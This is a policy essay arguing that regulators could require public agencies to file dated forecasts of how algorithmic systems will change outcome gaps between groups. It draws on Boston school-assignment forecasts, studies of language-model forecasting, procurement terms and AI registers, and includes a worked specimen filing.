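In 2013 Boston wanted to send pupils to schools closer to home, and the mayor asked two economists to forecast the effects of several plans. Under the plan the city chose, a typical applicant to the first kindergarten year lost 16 options, kept 9 and gained 3. The economists published their final predictions before families applied. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (Pathak and Shi, 2018) compares those predictions with what happened in each of 14 neighbourhoods.

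The forecasts covered families' chances of getting into a good school, how far pupils would travel and how many would have no place. Two statistical models estimated families' preferences from past applications. A much simpler rule assumed that families prefer schools with better test results and, among similar schools, the nearest one. In an earlier test on the previous year's data, the statistical models had been more accurate than the simple rule in five of six comparisons.

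After the reform, the statistical models still did better than the simple rule for the first kindergarten year. For the second, the simple rule did about as well overall, and slightly better at forecasting access to good schools and the number of pupils without a place.

The main reason was that the applicants differed from those the researchers had projected, using data on the number and type of applicants in the previous four years. When the researchers ran the old models on the actual applicants, the models beat the simple rule for both years. Refitting the models to the new applications hardly improved them, so families' preferences had changed little.

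The equivalent error in the outcome-gap formula is an error in the profile shares. An agency can update those shares with a shadow run just before launch. It can also calculate the gap for several plausible mixes of clients. Pathak and Shi recommend this kind of check after their experience in Boston.

In the 1970s Daniel McFadden used a similar method to forecast how many people would use San Francisco's new railway. He later called the forecasts quite accurate but added, "We were lucky to be so accurate", in a passage Pathak and Shi quote.

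### Asking experts and language models

An agency with no suitable records can ask people what they expect. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the real effect. Experts in the relevant field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. An agency would therefore do better to average many forecasts than to rely on its most confident specialist.

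Language models can now produce such forecasts too. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, tested GPT-4 on 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The model was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, but it overestimated the effects. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. Correlation can be high even when the predicted sizes are wrong. For example, forecasts of 4, 8 and 12 points correlate perfectly with actual effects of 2, 4 and 6 points.

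Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, directly tested how well AI models predict the size of effects. The models received researchers' registered plans for studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and predicted the results without internet access. Each model's test used only papers released after its training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

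For an outcome with a rate of 43 per cent, such as long-term unemployment, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.6 percentage points. Errors of that size would be small enough to help the imaginary office judge whether its course lowers the risk by 15 points or by 5, but they are more than three times the 0.8-point change it hopes to see in the gap between women and men.

The plans in this test yielded 14,103 questions, but Vivalt could match only 5,307 of them to a published result, and only 1,459 remained in the main analysis. Vivalt notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. An agency that has not decided what its caseworkers will do with a score would have less to put in the prompt.

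#### When imitation is not enough

Language models have done much worse when researchers asked them to play individual participants. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on trials that encouraged Covid-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden, using GPT-4o and four open-weight models, all far behind the current best. Without data from the trial, the models' predicted vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points, but four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

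The researchers then trained the models further on a pilot sample from each trial. The predicted vaccination rates became realistic, but the predicted effects reproduced the pilot's errors. In Ghana, where the pilot had only ten or eleven villages for each version of the programme, a large cash payment seemed to lower vaccination by 6.9 points. In the villages held back for testing, it raised vaccination by 11.2 points. Across both trials, the trained models' errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of a forecast of no effect.

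Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found a similar problem with climate messages in 62 countries. Three small, older models imitated people's answers almost as well as simple regressions trained on human data. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error, and were less accurate for what people did than for what they believed. Choosing the prompt that best imitated the control group made the effect estimates worse in 8 of 9 comparisons.

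Vivalt's results probably differ from those of the other two studies partly because Vivalt used newer and larger models. The tasks also differed, since Vivalt asked for the size of an effect, while the other two studies calculated effects from simulated individuals. Batistoni and colleagues point out that good average accuracy across many studies is weak evidence of accuracy for a particular intervention in a particular place. They add that models trained on large collections of experiments have shown much of their accuracy on closely related studies, not on a new intervention with new people.

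A new programme can still affect people in a familiar way. Nobody in the Mexican villages had received a school grant, but families had always weighed school against the wages a child could earn. Jobseekers, by contrast, may never have faced anything like being labelled high-risk by a computer.

### Forecasts for separate groups

Accurate averages can hide large errors for particular groups. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares the responses of people and language models in an affordable-housing experiment. The table shows the difference between homeowners' and renters' responses, for people and for Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model.

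| | People | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 |
| Simple average of the three | −0.285 | −0.242 |

Qwen's average is 15 per cent too small, which might be good enough for some purposes. But the model missed almost all of the difference among Republicans and exaggerated it among independents, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. Someone who used it to forecast how the parties would differ would have ranked Republicans at the wrong end.

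Other work suggests that such errors fall unevenly. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review, mentions a study in which language models could predict the results of economic field experiments but had blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted people's answers to a question about vaccine safety, and their errors were 1.4 to 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats. That test covered opinions, not the effects of a policy, but a forecaster would need the same breakdown by group before using a model to predict a gap in outcomes between groups.

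Vivalt's questions covered both average effects and effects on subgroups, and the overall error of 2.6 points combines the two. An agency therefore cannot use that figure as the likely error for women or disabled jobseekers, and it has even less reason to use it for the difference between two groups.

### How closely these fields resemble an agency's algorithm

| Field | What it shares with an algorithm in a public agency | What is different |
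|---|---|---|
| Environmental statements | Predictions about one project, before approval | Much of the forecast concerns nature, which does not respond to rules |
| Regulatory costs | People may not comply, and may find new ways of working | Audits check total costs, not who bears them |
| Tax and benefit models | Results for separate groups | Fixed rules leave officials little discretion |
| Mexico's school grant | Records from before the launch, a poverty index that helped decide who was eligible, and a randomised check | Most eligible families took part instead of competing for a few places |
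| Boston's schools | An algorithm allocates scarce places | Staff do not decide case by case |
| Forecasts of experiments | Estimates for programmes that nobody has tried | Most concern people's response to an offer or message |

Boston is the closest match because a public agency was allocating too few good places, and results were available for separate neighbourhoods. But the computer's allocation was final, and none of these records covers a case where an official reads a score and decides whether to follow it. Their forecast errors therefore don't reflect a major source of uncertainty in many projections.

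## What a regulator could require

No rule now in force makes an agency forecast how its AI system will change an outcome gap. A regulator could set out such a duty in about a page. Before launch, the agency would have to file:

- the outcome it will measure, and the current rate of that outcome in each group
- the decision rule, including the number of places and what staff may do when they disagree with a score
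- the expected rate for each group and the expected gap, as ranges
- the assumptions behind those ranges, each marked as tested or untested
- the results to expect if officials or the public respond differently
- the date on which it will compare the forecast with what happened
- the results that would make it review the system

The agency should choose which outcome to measure before it calculates anything, because the choice can change which design looks best. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a cash programme in Ethiopia whose managers could spend money on surveys to find poor households or on payments to more of them. When success meant the number of poor households reached, the best plan expanded surveys and payments together. When helping the very poorest counted for more, the best plan spent much of the early budget on surveys. An agency that could choose its measure afterwards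 might pick the one that favoured the system it already wanted.

### A specimen entry

The imaginary office with 2,000 jobseekers could fill in the form as follows. It plans to launch on 1 January 2028 and has done a shadow run and a staff study but no pilot.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Unemployed for more than a year without a break |
| Baseline | Last year's practice: 45.8% of women, 40.2% of men, a gap of 5.6 points |
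| Decision rule | A lottery for 400 training places among people the model labels high-risk. Caseworkers may depart from it if they record a reason |
| Forecast | Women 42.7–46.1%, men 38.1–41.1%, gap 1.6 to 8.0 points (central estimate 4.8) |
| What the ranges allow for | Errors of up to 5 points in past outcome rates, which may differ between women and men |
| Tested assumptions | Similar people have taken the course before (records). The model labels 60% of women and 40% of men high-risk (shadow run). Caseworkers will accept the lottery's results (staff study only) |
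| Untested assumptions | The records contain every reason for past choices. Women and men accept offers equally often. Trainees do not take jobs from other jobseekers |
| If caseworkers respond differently | They follow the rule for half of the places: gap of 5.2 points. They follow it for men only: 6.8 points |
| If jobseekers respond differently | 30% of women and 10% of men decline, and their places stay empty: 5.6 points |
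| Comparison dates | January 2029 for places, January 2030 for outcomes |
| The office will review the system if | women fill 225 or fewer of the first year's 400 places; or lottery winners' long-term unemployment is less than 10 points below losers'; or the gap exceeds 8.4 points |

The forecast range for the gap includes today's 5.6 points, so the office cannot promise that the system will reduce the gap. It can say that it expects a small reduction if the course works as well as the records suggest.

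Triggering a review whenever the measured gap fails to fall below 5.6 points would cause too many false alarms. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the measured gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so even if the true gap fell to 4.8 points as forecast, the office would measure 5.6 or more about 36 per cent of the time. Raising the trigger to 8.4 points would cut false alarms to about 5 per cent, but the office would then miss most real problems. For example, if caseworkers followed the rule only for men and the true gap rose to 6.8 points, the measured gap would exceed 8.4 less than a quarter of the time.

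The number of places is a better early warning, and the office has it a year sooner. If everything goes to plan, women will get about 240 places, and the chance of 225 or fewer, which would set off the trigger, is about 3 per cent. If caseworkers follow the rule for only half of the places, that chance rises to nearly three in four.

The lottery also lets the office measure the course's effect by comparing winners with losers. A trigger at 10 points is midway between the 15-point effect in the records and the 5-point effect expected if caseworkers used to pick the most motivated people. It would give the wrong answer about 6 per cent of the time, whether the true effect is 15 points or 5.

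### Dividing the work between developer and agency

A regulator can hold the developer to the error rates it reports for each group, to an accurate description of the data behind them, and to the uses it advertises. The outcome gap depends on the agency's places, staff and intended use, so the agency, not the developer, has to answer for the forecast of that gap, as well as for the decision rule and the later comparison, even if a consultant does the calculations.

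A developer's performance figures may not hold at a new agency. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that the company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. Hundreds of American hospitals had used the model by the time a 2021 study put the figure at 63 per cent.

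The most useful thing a purchase contract can give an agency is therefore a test of the model on the agency's own past cases before it commits to buying. The imaginary office needs this test to find out how many women and men the model labels high-risk, because it doesn't have the model and the supplier doesn't have its records.

The contract should also give the agency:

- error rates for each group, with the number of people in the test and the source of their records
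- a list of the model's inputs
- a log of every score and the version of the model that produced it
- the right to bring in an independent auditor
- notice of updates and time to test them
- access to the logs after the contract ends

Without the last of these, an office with a one-year contract could lose the logs before it compares outcomes in January 2030.

Recent proposals contain similar terms. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists testing information, audit rights, record retention and support at the end of a contract among its priorities. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, proposes extending the right of review to a supplier's own suppliers and naming an office with authority to pause or end the system's use. The parties to a contract can divide tasks and liability, but as *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* points out, they cannot change the legal role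 that the AI Act gives each of them.

#### When the supplier updates the model

Suppose the supplier updates the imaginary office's model, and the new version misses 100 of the 600 high-risk women because it counts a series of short part-time contracts as steady work. The lottery now covers 500 women and 400 men, so women get about 222 places instead of 240. The gap is 5.3 points instead of 4.8, which removes two thirds of the forecast improvement. The overall rate stays at 42.0 per cent, so an office that monitored only that rate would miss the change.

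The office can catch this by keeping a fixed set of old cases and running every new version on them before it goes live. If no label changes, an entry in the log is enough. If the new labels would move more than, say, 10 places from one group to another, the office should recalculate the forecast and keep using the old version until it has finished.

Several works on procurement propose parts of this procedure. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) includes an approval process for updates, and *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) includes update logs and agreed triggers for returning to an earlier version. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises buyers to update their file on a supplier whenever the model version changes. The template clauses in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) would require suppliers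 to deliver evidence with each release and run tests that others can repeat. The paper does not claim that any agency has adopted these clauses.

Assistants built on another company's language model are harder to control, because the supplier may not decide when that model changes. The contract for such an assistant should keep the same model version for a set period, or at least guarantee notice before it changes. Either way, the agency can run its own tests, such as checking whether the new version omits different facts when it summarizes old files.

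### What suppliers and agencies disclose now

A coalition of American state and local governments asks suppliers to fill in an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score because they gave little or no relevant information. Performance results were missing from 21 forms, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the test contained.

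The suppliers had reasons for being vague. The forms are voluntary and mostly public, and some companies saw them as a chance to advertise. Others feared that competitors would copy their methods. Those who built on another company's model often did not know what data had gone into it. A regulator could reduce some of this vagueness by publishing the agency's forecast while letting suppliers give details of the model in confidence. That would not help suppliers who lack the information or stop others from leaving out bad results. Employees may be the only people who know about those results, and Katyal argues for whistleblower protection as a way to reduce secrecy around AI in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

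Public agencies also leave gaps in what they disclose. Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, covers 409 systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that the entries describe technical abilities and expected savings but rarely explain how staff should interpret the output or what training they get. One entry describes a border agency tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. It says almost nothing about what officers do with a flag, partly because the register has no separate field for that information. Das and colleagues also cite a finding that only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools in Canada had a publicly available government assessment, though some of those tools may not have needed one.

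American agencies have to answer questions about impacts, but *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) found that 102 of the high-impact systems in use in the 2025 federal inventory (44.9 per cent) had no answer about potential impacts. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102, so the overall rate mostly reflects one department rather than federal agencies in general. A regulator could have fixed most of the problem by sending that department's forms back to be completed.

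A longer form may not help. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares registers covering 72 countries. The American inventory covered 21 of the paper's 23 topics, more than any other, but agencies had filled in only 55 per cent of the answers on average. Argentina's register covered five topics and had no missing answers. Longer forms also contain harder questions, so length alone may not explain the difference. Still, the difference is a reason to limit a forecasting duty to the seven items above and to refuse a filing with blanks. An agency that doesn't know something should have to write "not known", so that readers can distinguish this from "does not apply" and "withheld".

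### The case for a duty

An agency that writes down a forecast has to state things it would otherwise leave vague. To produce its ranges, the imaginary office must decide how far to trust its old records, which leads it to ask how caseworkers used to choose people for the course. A written forecast in Virginia could have drawn attention, before the launch, to judges' leniency towards young defendants.

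A forecast also lets an agency compare designs while they are still easy to change. The table shows three ways for the imaginary office to share out 400 places among high-risk people. It gives the gap for each, first assuming that the course is as effective as the records suggest, and then assuming that caseworkers used to pick the keenest people.

| Places for women and men | Gap if the course lowers risk by 15 points | Gap if it lowers risk by 5 points |
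|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 6.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 240 and 160 (lottery) | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |
| 300 and 100 | 3.0 points | 4.6 points |

The office can be more confident about which design leaves the smaller gap than about how large the gap will be. The size depends heavily on the assumption, but the ranking doesn't, because moving a place from a high-risk man to a high-risk woman narrows the gap as long as the course helps both sexes. The ranking doesn't settle which design to choose, since men would lose more if women got 300 places, and that design may break equality law.

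At least one of the designs should leave out the new model. It could use a simple rule based on past unemployment, for example, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues suggest could do nearly as well as a model in Germany.

Finally, outsiders can check a dated forecast, provided that nobody can quietly replace it. In its 2024 inventory, the Department of Veterans Affairs described the data behind a model called the Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among its inputs. Das, Vashistha and colleagues found that the 2025 entry left these questions blank. A regulator should keep every version of a forecast and require agencies to add corrections with a date and a reason.

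### Objections

#### False precision

A newspaper may print "4.8 points" and leave out the range. The agency can reduce this risk by publishing the range first and stating in the same sentence whether it includes zero improvement. The range is also uncertain, because the imaginary office based it on a judgement about how wrong its old outcome rates could be and left out refusals and displacement, so the form lists the untested assumptions next to the numbers. If an agency has no basis for judging how wrong its old rates could be, it should file the worst-case range and say that it cannot tell whether the gap will grow or shrink.

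#### Box-ticking

*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) gives the most developed version of this objection. Impact assessments are meant to make developers think about harm early enough to prevent it, and to create a record that others can learn from. Only the people building a system have the knowledge to assess it, so the law has to leave them some discretion. Companies that want to avoid liability and protect their profits can use that discretion to comply only on paper. Selbst therefore expects better designs only from organisations that feel a social obligation. The record can still be useful even if compliance is incomplete.

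Selbst writes about private companies, but an agency that has already paid for a system also has a reason to forecast a good result. Some agencies wrote very little in the American inventories. In 2025, agencies had to explain why certain systems did not count as high-impact after all. The Department of Justice gave the same sentence, which repeated the legal definition, in all 32 of its explanations. Other systems were not subject to the questions at all. Of the 272 systems that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer classed as high-impact a year later. The rules required no explanation for 28 of them, and 18 had none.

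A regulator can make the duty to forecast harder to avoid by tying it to the kind of decision, such as allocating training places or selecting people for checks, so that an agency cannot escape it by reclassifying its system. The regulator can also pick some filings at random and ask the agency to repeat the calculation in front of an inspector, which would expose copied text.

An agency could still deliberately file a range so wide that no result could contradict it. The regulator could respond by requiring a trial whenever the range is too wide to distinguish improvement from harm. An agency that narrowed its range to avoid the trial would risk being shown wrong on the comparison date.

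#### Cost to small agencies

A small town may have no statistician and too few cases to make a separate forecast for each group. Kuehnert and colleagues report that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers from suppliers. Making each town produce its own forecast would waste money and give poor results.

A national body could supply the method and do the calculations for agencies below a certain size. Towns that buy the same system could pool their outcome records, though each town's forecast would still need to use its own mix of clients and its own decision rule. A town with no outcome records could file its assumptions and count who gets what.

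If a regulator exempts some systems to save money, the exemption should depend on whether a system's output can influence a decision about a person. Exempting "internal" tools would be a mistake, because about 86 per cent of the systems in Canada's register are for government employees, including the border tool that flags travellers.

#### Delay to useful systems

Waiting can also harm people. If a filing requirement had delayed the risk score in the Colorado child protection trial by a year, more children might have been injured. But Selbst counts slower development as a possible benefit, because it gives the public time to comment and regulators time to learn.

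Whether an agency should have to wait before launch depends on what the system does. If the system offers help, the agency could start a staged rollout as soon as it has filed a complete forecast, without waiting for approval, because the slowest step, comparing outcomes, comes after launch. If the system selects people for investigation, the agency should complete a shadow run first, because a mistake could leave someone without benefits for months.

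#### Legitimacy for systems that should not exist

Wang and colleagues object to a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimization. These use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. The researchers found 47 examples, examined eight closely, and identified seven recurring flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
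- The recorded outcome may not be the one that matters.
- The training data may not match the place where the agency uses the model.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict by any method.
- Technical adjustments cannot remove differences in performance between groups.
- People may lack a real way to challenge a decision, and providing one costs much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

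Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws. On this view, requiring forecasts could do harm by making a bad system look respectable. Once an agency publishes a table of expected results, people may debate whether the gap is 4.8 or 5.2 points instead of whether a computer should be scoring people at all.

Part of the objection supports a duty to forecast. In the version published in 2024, Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws make predictive optimization "fail on its own terms", meaning by the standards its supporters set. A forecast tests whether a planned system fails by those standards. It has to cover the effect of the decision, the choice of outcome, the match between old and new cases, differences between groups, and people's reactions. An agency that did this honestly would sometimes find that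 its planned system achieves nothing.

A forecast cannot show that people have a fair chance to challenge a decision, or that it is acceptable to judge someone by what similar people did. A system could narrow every outcome gap and still fail on both counts. The regulator should settle those questions separately, and the law should state that a completed forecast is not evidence that a system is lawful. Officials and journalists may still treat the filing as approval, but the statement makes this less likely.

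Selbst also warns that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, so a modest duty could take the place of a stronger one. For uses such as facial recognition, Selbst accepts that there may be a case for skipping assessments in favor of tougher rules.

### Three alternatives

A regulator could ask for less than a forecast, or for something different. The table shows how each approach would deal with one problem in the imaginary office, where caseworkers follow the new rule for men but not for women and the gap grows to 6.8 points.

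| Duty | What the regulator knows before full launch | When the problem would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe assumptions only | The office assumes that caseworkers will follow the rule | Only if somebody decides to check | No figure to compare with the result |
| Run a trial | How caseworkers behaved in the trial | During the trial | Too small to measure most changes in the gap |
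| Monitor after launch, with power to stop | Nothing about this system | After a year, if the office counts places by sex | Clients bear the harm first |
| File a forecast | How much the gap would grow if this happened | After a year, through the trigger on places | Depends on untested assumptions |

**Describing assumptions** takes the least work and avoids false precision. It suits an agency with no outcome records. But a list doesn't show which assumptions matter most. The imaginary office would list "women and men accept offers equally often" as one item among many, and would not learn that a plausible difference in refusals could cancel the whole improvement. Written descriptions are also the easiest to copy from one system to the next.

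**A trial** produces better evidence than any calculation from old records, so a regulator should prefer one where it is feasible and the decisions are reversible. The agency still needs a forecast first, because it has to know how large a change to look for before it can decide how many people to include. The imaginary office can also see from its forecast that the effect of the course is the weakest part of its case, so it can test that effect in a much smaller trial than it would need to measure the gap.

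**Monitoring** is the only way to catch some problems, such as officials who gradually stop using the score. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* distinguishes assessments before launch, which rely on earlier uses and tests, from later ones, which can examine actual consequences. But by the time the imaginary office has outcomes for everyone who registered in the first year, another 2,000 people will have gone through the system. The power to stop the system also requires a standard for when to use it. If nobody recorded the baseline and the expected result before launch, the agency can argue that any result is normal.

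These duties work better together, and the forecast can help a regulator decide how much of the other duties to require. If a system only offers extra help and no group does worse anywhere in the forecast range, monitoring may be enough. The forecast range for the imaginary office includes a wider gap than today's, so the office should launch in stages and use its lottery to test the course. A system that selects people for investigation should stay in a shadow run until the agency has tested the assumptions under which one group could suffer more wrongful checks.
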